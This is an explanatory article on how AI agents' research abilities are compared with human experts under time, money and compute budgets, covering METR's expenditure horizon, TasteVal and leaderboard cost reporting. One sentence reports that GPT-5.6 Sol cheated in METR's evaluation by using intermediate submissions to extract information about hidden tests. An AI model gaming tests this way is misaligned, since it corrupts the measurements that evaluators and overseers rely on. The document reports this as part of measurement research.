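Equal hours are the easiest budget to explain, but only people need sleep, so evaluators can count either elapsed time or just the time a person actively works. Experiments may keep running overnight under either rule. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that counted active time. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight active hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had AI help, the study compares two assistants and does not show how an agent would do alone or how a person would do without AI.

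Comparing AI systems with human experts by cost puts salaries, tokens and GPUs on one scale, which is useful to a company deciding which to pay for. But the result depends on wages and prices, and on which costs the evaluator includes. For example, RE-Bench plotted scores against spending but left out the cost of the computing used in experiments.

Giving people and agents equal experimental resources best matches the conditions of a laboratory with one instrument and a fixed supply of samples. Because this does not limit how long either can think, the comparison measures how well each uses an experiment but not how much time or compute each spends thinking.

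A system can outperform human experts on one of these measures and do worse than them on another. METR's measures of human-equivalent ability differ mainly in which of these quantities they track.

### Time horizon and expenditure horizon

The curve that Kwa and colleagues fit to find the 50% time horizon, described earlier, also gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

h_q = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

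Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness from the earlier formula, with natural logarithms. If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A smaller β widens the gap between the two horizons.

The time-horizon measure accounts for human time but not for the compute an agent uses. Kwa and colleagues gave their models enough tokens for success rates to level off. Where scores keep rising with more tokens, the measured horizon depends on the token cap, as AISI showed by measuring horizons under two caps. The measure also scores each run only as a success or failure, so it discards information on tasks where solutions vary in quality.

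Results also depend on the rules for judging success. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. For example, the model had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR's update for the last quarter of the year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

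An expenditure horizon compares people and agents at equal spending. It is the highest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person:

X = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

The agent is the better use of the money at budgets below X, where the curves cross, and the person is the better use above it. This assumes that the agent leads at first and the curves cross only once, as they did in RE-Bench and PaperBench. If the agent stays ahead at every budget, X has no finite value. If the curves have similar slopes, a small error in either can change X a lot.

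Spending exactly X on the agent saves nothing, because a person would have achieved as much for the same money. The largest saving comes earlier:

saving = the maximum over x of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x]

For example, if an agent achieves for $700 what would cost $2,500 in human labour, and then stops improving, it saves $1,800. Even though the expenditure horizon is $2,500, a company should stop paying for the agent at $700 and spend the rest of its budget on human labour.

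### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026 and tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate what progress costs with human labour, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These took about 142 hours in total and improved the training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind all the contributions, based on their code. This gave about 10 hours per 1%, but the model's estimates were too low for the six records from the interviews, and correcting for that raised the figure to about 16. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

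That figure is uncertain and probably too low. It leaves out the research papers that inspired some of the ideas, as well as background thinking and conversation, which one contributor estimated at about 500 hours over the year, spread over 18 records. This would add almost 28 hours per record, more than the 24 hours the contributors reported spending on a typical record. The estimate also omits computing costs, but these matter much less. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across a combined 25 records, or about $240 to $320 per record.

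METR then gave six models one run each, starting from the record of March 2026. Each run had 32 GPUs available and could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000. The agents ran many experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so two agents with the same budget could have had very different amounts left for reasoning.

Some of the progress that every agent appeared to make was noise. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will tend to keep one whose timing was fast by chance. If 650 equally good variants were each timed once, the best would look about three standard errors faster than it was. GPT-5.5 produced about that many variants, although METR's harness encouraged agents to repeat promising tests. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus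 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with an expenditure horizon of $0.

The other four models had horizons from about $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a confirmed gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. Human contributors would have gained about 4% for $10,000 at METR's estimated rate.

A cheaper harness would not have lengthened these horizons much. Once an agent's curve is flat at a gain of g, and each 1% costs c in human labour, the curves cross at

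X = g × c

Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.32% when its curve met the human line, which corresponds to $3,300 at $2,500 per 1% gain. Reaching the same gain for a tenth of the money would increase the saving, but people would still overtake the agent at about $3,300.

The formula also shows how strongly the horizon depends on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
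|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes with the lowest estimate. The $14,400 in the last row exceeds the $10,000 limit on the cost of a run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have made no further progress. That run is censored, and a longer one might have given a longer horizon.

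Counting only the changes worth adopting lowers the agents' results further. The contest's maintainer judged that such changes produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Other changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target, and most of what the agents tried was fine-tuning of settings.

METR explains the early plateaus by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly collects the apples there, and a second run with another $1,000 finds mostly the same ones, so doubling the budget does not double the gain. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. The analogy implies that the agent does well compared with people at small budgets and badly at large ones, and that taking the best of k runs cannot make up for an inability to find new kinds of improvement.

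### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) equalized computing for experiments instead of money. It used eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each participant could use one GPU for 40 hours within at most 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the GPU was busy counted toward the 40 hours, so thinking between experiments did not use them up.

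To separate research decisions from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had every participant, human or AI, describe experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them and reported the results. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task was the best expert attempt.

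The main result is a compute multiplier:

M = GPU time the expert needs to reach a score / GPU time the model needs to reach it

M is the time the expert took to reach a given score divided by the time the model took, where the score is the worse of their two final scores. If an expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, M is 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert had passed after 10, M is 0.25. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn measured M against Claude Opus 5 and then converted it to the human scale, because a direct comparison with an expert doesn't count any progress the model makes beyond the expert's best score.

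They also report the final score alone, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Opus 5, made to think longer | 2.11 (1.47–2.96) | 1.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
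| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with GPU time as the best experts, but its final score was only 14% higher. Both figures can be true because scores rise slowly late in a run. If each doubling of GPU time adds 0.12 to the score, gaining 0.14 takes more than twice the GPU time.

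The same effect changes how fast AI seems to improve. In the same runs, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

The human baseline is the best result from two or more experts on each task, while the models' results are averages over about six runs. This best-of-k selection favors the experts, so Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert would be larger. But the experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. A monitor rejected experiments that were too vague, and it rejected 69% fewer of the experts' proposals in the last 10 GPU-hours than in the first 10. Rejections used no GPU time, but they took up the experts' time and attention.

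Other resources were far from equal.

| Average per run, unless stated | Claude Opus 5.5 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPU limit | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Experiments proposed | 24 | 49 |
| Time (median) | 48 hours elapsed, across all models | 67 hours worked |
| Cost, including GPU time | $282 | $9,123 |

The experts cost 32 times as much, mostly because they were paid $119 an hour. Matching spending instead of GPU time would have allowed Opus 5.5 many more runs or much longer thinking. Requiring Claude Opus 5 to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first, raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38, but the uncertainty range includes no gain.

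In these results, unlike in RE-Bench, experts did not overtake the models as the time budget grew. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated all the results as if the runs had ended earlier, although the participants had planned for 40 hours. Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 GPU-hours onwards. They also found no clear evidence that experts would overtake the models after 40 hours. When they plotted scores against money on four of the tasks, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost throughout, so its expenditure horizon is undefined within the observed budgets.

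### Why the two results can both hold

Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both studies, so it offers the most direct comparison. On TasteVal, it matched the best experts at about a thirtieth of their cost. On NanoGPT, its whole confirmed gain was worth about $3,750 of human labour, but the run could cost up to $10,000.

The starting points probably explain much of the difference. TasteVal's tasks were new, and participants began near a naive solution with plenty of easy improvements left. The NanoGPT agents began with a program that 38 contributors, some with help from AI, had been improving for almost two years, so few easy improvements remained. Jaffe and Sherburn's analysis fits this explanation. They had a language model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. TasteVal rewards quick, skilful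 use of known methods, which helps less on a program that already contains most of them.

The human experts also differed in how well they knew the tasks. TasteVal's experts knew their fields but were new to the tasks, while the NanoGPT contributors had months of experience with the code they were improving. The budgets also paid for different things. Forty hours on TasteVal's single GPU cost $100, whereas METR's agents had 32 GPUs and spent most of their budgets on experiments.

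The NanoGPT figures also come from models at least a generation behind the current ones. METR has since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, on a constrained version of the contest called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at work whose results are easy to check, largely because of strong results on that task. The July horizons therefore probably understate what current agents can do, even on heavily optimized programs.

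A research group can learn more from TasteVal if it is starting on a new problem with a clear measure of success, and more from NanoGPT if it hopes to improve a mature process by another 5%.

### Experts in a laboratory

In laboratory science, materials and instruments can cost much more than the person or agent directing the work, so the more relevant comparison gives both the same experimental resources. In a hypothetical campaign, for example, the experiments might cost $50,000, expert labour $9,000 and an agent $300.

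| Invented campaign | Experiments | Labour or agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $50,000 | $9,000 | $59,000 |
| Agent that needs as many experiments | $50,000 | $300 | $50,300 |
| Agent that is 2.3 times as efficient | $21,700 | $300 | $22,000 |

An agent that costs one-thirtieth as much as the expert saves only 15% of the total cost if it needs as many experiments. If the same agent uses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert, it saves 63%.

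It is unknown whether agents have such an advantage in a laboratory. TasteVal's tasks give feedback with little noise, usually in less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores. The strongest experts also began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Where a measurement takes a day and varies from batch to batch, the experts' habit of measuring this variation could help more than it did on TasteVal.

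## The case for reporting constrained and unconstrained results

Most people who use a benchmark score have no expert's result to compare it with. They have one number per system, measured at a budget that somebody else chose. A simple remedy is to publish two results, one from runs with a short time limit and one from runs with a limit so high that it should rarely matter. The argument for doing so has four premises:

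1. Scores depend on the budget.
2. The dependence differs between systems, so no single budget is neutral.
3. Readers ask different questions. A buyer wants to know what a system delivers at a price, and a risk assessor wants to know the most it could do.
4. Evaluators can measure both at a bearable cost.

AISI and McFadyen et al. defend the claims about budgets and readers, although they want scores over a range of budgets, not just two. METR is more cautious and considers one fixed budget enough for most purposes if scores level off early. The claim about cost is the most open to doubt, and even McFadyen et al. describe measurement over a wide range as costly.

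### Paying for a higher score

Calls to publish costs alongside scores predate most current agents. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) re-tested three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. As a simple baseline, they called GPT-4 again whenever its code failed the example tests, up to five times, raising the randomness slightly each time. This baseline was about as accurate as the best of the three agents, and one of the three cost more than 50 times as much as the baseline.

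Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators must control for cost even if they only want to find good designs, because anyone can raise a score by paying for more attempts. They cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved almost no problems with one attempt each, over 15% with 1,000 attempts each, and over 30% with a million.

More compute does not always help, however. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared two levels of reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, accuracy at the higher level was the same or lower. The first premise therefore holds for many tasks but not all, and evaluators have to measure the effect to know whether it holds for theirs.

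### No neutral budget

Some systems can gain more than others from a larger budget, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. On school mathematics with 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 95%, and LLaMA had fallen below second place. The leader also changed on the other two benchmarks, though the final leads were too small to be conclusive. These are older models, and 4,096 tokens is a tiny budget for a research agent.

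*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found differences between models on scientific work. Each agent had 5, 10 or 20 minutes to find a published specialist model and run it correctly, for example to estimate galaxies' distances from images or to predict how RNA molecules fold. Agents were scored by the share of the gap they closed between the language model alone and the specialist model.

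With the small and medium versions of the model Qwen3.5, more time let more runs finish but lowered the average score. With the largest version, more runs finished and the average score rose. The scores cover only finished runs, so extra time could lower the average just by letting weak runs finish. But the pattern largely held when Wiedmann and colleagues compared only the setups that finished under every limit. They suggest that a weaker agent may use the extra time to keep pursuing an unproductive approach until it has something to submit.

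More time can therefore help one system and hurt another, which is good support for the second premise. This alone does not show that a single budget is inadequate, because a 20-minute test would be enough if every reader had exactly 20 minutes.

### What different readers need

Readers of evaluations have different budgets. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task. A buyer who trusts the index would choose Astra, but a risk assessor learns little from the tie because it does not show which model would do better with ten times the budget.

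Guedes de Souza and Panisson regard answering within a token budget and answering given enough tokens as equally legitimate criteria, and show that the best model can differ between them on the same benchmark. On competition mathematics with a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B solved the most problems, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the problems where all four models finished their answers. The limit had cut off some of Qwen's longer answers. However, the problems that every model finished are probably easier than the rest, so Qwen's lead there does not prove that it would do best with unlimited tokens.

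In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the needs of researchers from those of buyers. Researchers who want to know whether a new design is better should give the systems equal resources and avoid dollar figures, since prices change and large companies may get lower ones. Buyers do need dollar figures, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend also publishing token counts, which let anyone recalculate the cost at current prices.

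Even an accurate cost figure can mislead a buyer whose use differs from the benchmark's. In the NovelQA benchmark, models get all the questions about a novel at once. Under that setup, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole novel, and is about as accurate. Users tend to ask one question at a time, and then the lookup system costs less than a twentieth as much, because the other system has to process the novel again for every question.

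*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) separates two budgets that a buyer has to set. The evaluation budget pays for comparing agents, and the deployment cap limits the cost of running the chosen one. The recommended agent has the highest estimated accuracy among those whose estimated running cost is within the cap. Two buyers with the same test results but different caps may therefore choose different agents. So the third premise is sound, but it supports publishing results at several budgets, not specifically at two.

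### What leaderboards publish now

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots accuracy against cost on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It marks the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that offer the best accuracy for their cost. The most expensive agent is on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. The frontier is quite different when Kapoor and colleagues draw it using tokens instead of dollars. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, is on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one. They do not report how long agents took, because they ran hundreds of machines in parallel and the model services slowed some of them down.

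*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has more than 2,400 scientific problems, from literature searches to complete computational research projects. It explicitly treats cost and access to tools as confounds. It calculates every agent's cost from one frozen price list and recalculates all costs when that list is updated. It also labels each agent by how open its code and model are, and by whether it used the standard tools. These include a literature search that returns only papers published before a fixed date, so later agents cannot benefit from newer papers.

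Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), for example, reports cost alongside score. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0% at $3.54 per problem and GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61. Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.6, by 2.7 points but cost 62% more. Most of the increase in both score and cost came from the complete research projects.

Other publishers report time. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists running time and output tokens beside the pass rate on 122 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% in 157 hours, and Kimi 3.1 Pro passed 43.4% in 61 hours, so Gemini passed three more tasks but took two and a half times as long. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

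Listing each resource separately is useful because systems can rank differently on each. In *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip-design benchmarks, Claude Haiku typically used more tokens than GPT-5 (208,000 versus 155,000) but finished in about a quarter of the time.

These figures all show what agents spent, not what they were allowed to spend. An agent that cost $1.61 per problem may have finished its work, or a limit may have stopped it. Each agent also has only one point per setting. AstaBench shows that GPT-5.5 cost less than half as much as Opus 4.7, but not what GPT-5.5 would have scored with another $1.93 per problem, so readers can't tell whether the ranking of the two would change with the budget.

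### Who can afford long runs

The main practical objection to unconstrained tests is their price. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Its organizers still left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected that evaluation to cost $20,000. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an independent reproduction cost $46,000. Research runs can be far more expensive. One described below took 8.7 days on eight high-end GPUs, or about 1,670 GPU-hours.

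Evaluators also have to repeat their runs. Wiedmann and colleagues found that 42% of their setups finished in some runs but not in others. Even among serious attempts, differences between setups explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from repeating the same setup. If r is the share explained with one run, the share explained with the average of n runs is

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

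With r = 0.46, five runs give R = 0.81, in line with the advice of Wiedmann and colleagues to use about five.

An evaluator can reduce the cost by giving the high budget to only some of the tasks. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks, with five runs on each:

| Invented plan | Hours of running time |
|---|---|
| 2-hour limit on all 100 tasks | 1,000 |
| 24-hour limit on all 100 tasks | 12,000 |
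| 2-hour limit on all tasks, 24-hour limit on ten of them | 2,200 |

An evaluator who already runs the 24-hour test can add the 2-hour test with 8% more run time. An evaluator who runs only the 2-hour test can also run ten of the tasks for 24 hours, which roughly doubles the total run time and gives only a rough estimate of how much the time limit affects results.

AISI also saves money by stopping the repeats once an estimate is precise enough, and it plans to forecast high-budget scores from cheaper runs. Work by Jorgensen and colleagues suggests that such forecasts may be better at estimating an average than at predicting which new tasks a model will solve. A risk assessor may care most about one dangerous task that no earlier model could complete, and a forecast is probably least reliable for such a task.

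The fourth premise is therefore reasonable for developers and government institutes that test AI systems on software tasks, but doubtful for small research groups. It will often be false in laboratory science, because a longer campaign also needs more materials and instrument time. Evaluators who can afford only the constrained test can still report how many runs ended because they reached the limit.

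### What "unconstrained" can mean

Another objection is that no test is completely unconstrained, so two evaluators may use the word for very different conditions. Some limits are easy to miss. By default, the programming tool in AstaBench returns a timeout message if code runs for more than five minutes, so even an agent with unlimited tokens could not run a ten-minute calculation in one step.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) shows how one limit can conceal another. Each coding agent had a compute budget and a cap of 40 experiments. In 95 runs, the agent used all 40 experiments but less than a quarter of its compute, because it chose experiments that needed little compute. Judged by compute alone, these runs might look as if the agent gave up early. Among runs with the same agent and model, those that used more compute tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This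 does not prove that more compute would have helped the other runs, because an agent may also keep going when its search is already succeeding.

The objection is right that "unconstrained" is the wrong word, and "high-budget" would be better. But the problem goes away if the evaluator publishes every cap, the share of runs that each cap ended, and the gain from the last doubling of the budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. That would give evaluators a test for whether a budget is high enough, though they would have to repeat it for each new generation of models.

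### Tight caps and early plateaus

A tight cap can also make it easier to tell strong systems apart. METR gives this as a reason to fix spending, citing AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens. If two systems solve 97 and 98 tasks out of 100 with a high cap, but 60 and 75 with a low one, only the low cap shows a clear difference between them.

That difference is in how much the systems achieve with few resources, and they may rank differently on harder tasks with a larger budget. The objection is a good reason to keep the constrained test, but not to drop the unconstrained one. If a high-budget test no longer separates the best systems, the evaluator needs harder tasks.

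When scores level off early, as on HealthBench, a second score may add little, and an evaluator can reasonably report just one and say why. But the evaluator has to check for the plateau first, and it may apply only to one way of using the budget, since separate short runs still helped on HealthBench. To limit the compute needed, the evaluator could repeat the high-budget test on only a few tasks whenever a new model appears.

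### Lucky results in long runs

A long run gives an agent more chances to find a good solution, but also more chances to mistake noise for progress. Some gains in METR's NanoGPT experiment disappeared on re-testing, so the objection is serious. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports a larger test on a related contest, with 153 runs across 18 models. Each run used eight GPUs, and some lasted more than a week. Agents had to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed error. They started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600.

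The table shows some of the results. Fewer steps are better.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, in the company's own harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 days |
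| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 days |

Claude Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 more during the rest of the run, so a one-day test would have shown about half of its improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was 80 steps ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 after 24 hours but 40 steps behind at the end, although the two runs were similar in length.

Luck could affect these figures in two ways. A training recipe may do well in its test by chance, so that the apparent improvement is not real. To guard against this, Prime Intellect trained every proposed record eight times and required the average to beat the target by a small margin. A recipe that was no better than the target would pass about one time in a thousand. An agent with 50 such recipes would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one through:

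1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even then, the error would probably be small. The public contest had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, while Prime Intellect's stricter test required 3,290. That 40-step difference is far smaller than the 284 steps Fable 5 gained after the first day.

A run can also go unusually well and produce a real result that a typical run of the same model would not match. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. At that point, two runs of the same model and harness typically differed by about 54 steps. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of three would be about 40 steps better than the average run. The 24-hour scores therefore overstate how well a typical run does, and each final score comes from a single selected run. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Opus 4.8 may have changed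 places by chance.

The long runs were also unequal because Prime Intellect spent more time on promising ones. When the company compared models after the same amount of time, number of experiments or output tokens, Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led, so extra time alone does not explain their success.

These results answer most of the objection. Repeated tests can remove false improvements from a long run, and false improvements can appear just as easily in a short run that tries hundreds of quick variants. Repeated tests don't show how a typical run would go, so the evaluator also has to continue several runs to the end and report all of them, which means the unconstrained result takes more time and compute. In a laboratory, the eight repeats would also use up measurements.

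### Alternatives to two scores

METR reviews several measures that need no human baseline, unlike the expenditure horizon it tried on NanoGPT. The table applies them to systems A and B from the invented example at the start. After 1, 8 and 24 hours, A scored 0.30, 0.40 and 0.42, and B scored 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60.

| Measure | A | B | What a reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 8 hours | 0.40 | 0.40 | A leads earlier and B leads later |
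| Score at the plateau | About 0.42 | None within 24 hours | How long A needed to get there |
| Time to reach 0.40 | 8 hours | 8 hours | What either system can do beyond the target |
| Time to reach 0.50 | Not within 24 hours | About 16 hours | A's early lead |
| Gain per doubling of time after 8 hours | 0.01 | 0.13 | How high the scores are |

The time or cost needed to reach a fixed score is useful for tracking how quickly systems become more efficient at tasks they can already do, but not for tracking progress at the frontier.

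METR also describes an expenditure-adjusted score, which subtracts the cost of the work. If each hour costs as much as c points of score are worth, the simplest version is

adjusted score = the maximum over x of [s(x) − c × x]

Suppose we deduct 0.01 points for each hour, to reflect what an hour is worth. A's best adjusted score is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32, at 8 hours. B's is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, at 24 hours, so B wins. If we double the deduction, A wins, with 0.28 after one hour against at most 0.24 for B. The ranking depends on how much an hour is worth relative to a point, and readers differ on that, so this measure suits a company that knows both values but not a public leaderboard.

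Readers can calculate any of these measures from the whole score curve. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting it, along with the rules for submissions, feedback and parallel attempts. But a curve from one long run may not match the results of runs with shorter deadlines, since agents like those in *AgentTime* adjust their work to the time they expect to have. An average curve also hides tasks on which a larger budget lowers the score. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, went from a right answer to a wrong one as the limit rose, even after they excluded answers that the limit had cut off.

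Two scores are enough if they are close together and put the systems in the same order. In the example, scores at 1 and 24 hours would show that A and B change places, but not that the change happens at about 8 hours. A buyer with a six-hour deadline would need a third test. *TML-Bench* already publishes results for three limits. A sensible minimum for a long task is one test with an announced deadline and one high-budget test scored at several points. If the order changes, the evaluator can add tests with announced deadlines in between.

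### A filled-in report

In an invented example, an agent uses an automated laboratory to raise the yield of one reaction in the production of a drug. Each round takes a day and includes up to 24 reactions. The evaluator carries out five runs in each of two setups. Every day, the agent names the best reaction conditions it has found so far. The evaluator tests them eight more times and never shows the agent the results. The score is the average yield in these tests.

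| Budget or rule | Three-day test | High-budget test | Did the agent know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock limit | 3 days | 30 days | Yes, and it could check the time left |
| Labelling budget | 96 reactions | 480 reactions | Yes |
| Token budget, read and written | 50 million | 500 million | No |
| Money for model calls | No separate cap | No separate cap | Yes |
| Hardware | One 16-thread server | One 16-thread server | Yes |
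| If the agent stops early | The run ends | One standard reminder, then the run ends | No |
| Labels supplied at the start | 1,200 earlier reactions | 1,200 earlier reactions | Yes |
| Feedback during the run | Yield of every reaction ordered | Yield of every reaction ordered | Yes |

The report also describes how engineers prepared by tuning the harness on two other reactions, which took three weeks and 400 laboratory tests. The developer has not disclosed whether the model's training data covered the target reaction.

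| Result | Three-day test | High-budget test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ended by the time limit | 5 | 0 |
| Runs ended by the labelling budget | 0 | 3, on day 20 |
| Runs ended by the token budget | 0 | 0 |
| Runs ended by the agent | 0 | 2, on days 12 and 16 |
| Median tokens used | 8 million | 60 million |
| Average cost of model calls | $40 | $300 |
| Average cost of reactions ordered | $1,440 | $8,450 |
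| Average yield on day 3 (lowest and highest run) | 61% (52–68%) | 55% (46–63%) |
| Average yield on day 7 | – | 66% (58–73%) |
| Average yield on day 14 | – | 74% (67–80%) |
| Average yield at the end | 61% (52–68%) | 77% (69–83%) |

A company that needs an answer in three days should expect a yield of about 61%. On day 3, the agents in the high-budget test were six points behind, perhaps because they were still exploring, but the ranges overlap and the difference may be due to chance. The final 77% is a lower bound on what the system could achieve, because three of the five runs ended when the agent had no reactions left. Those three might have done better with a larger labelling budget, but not with more time.
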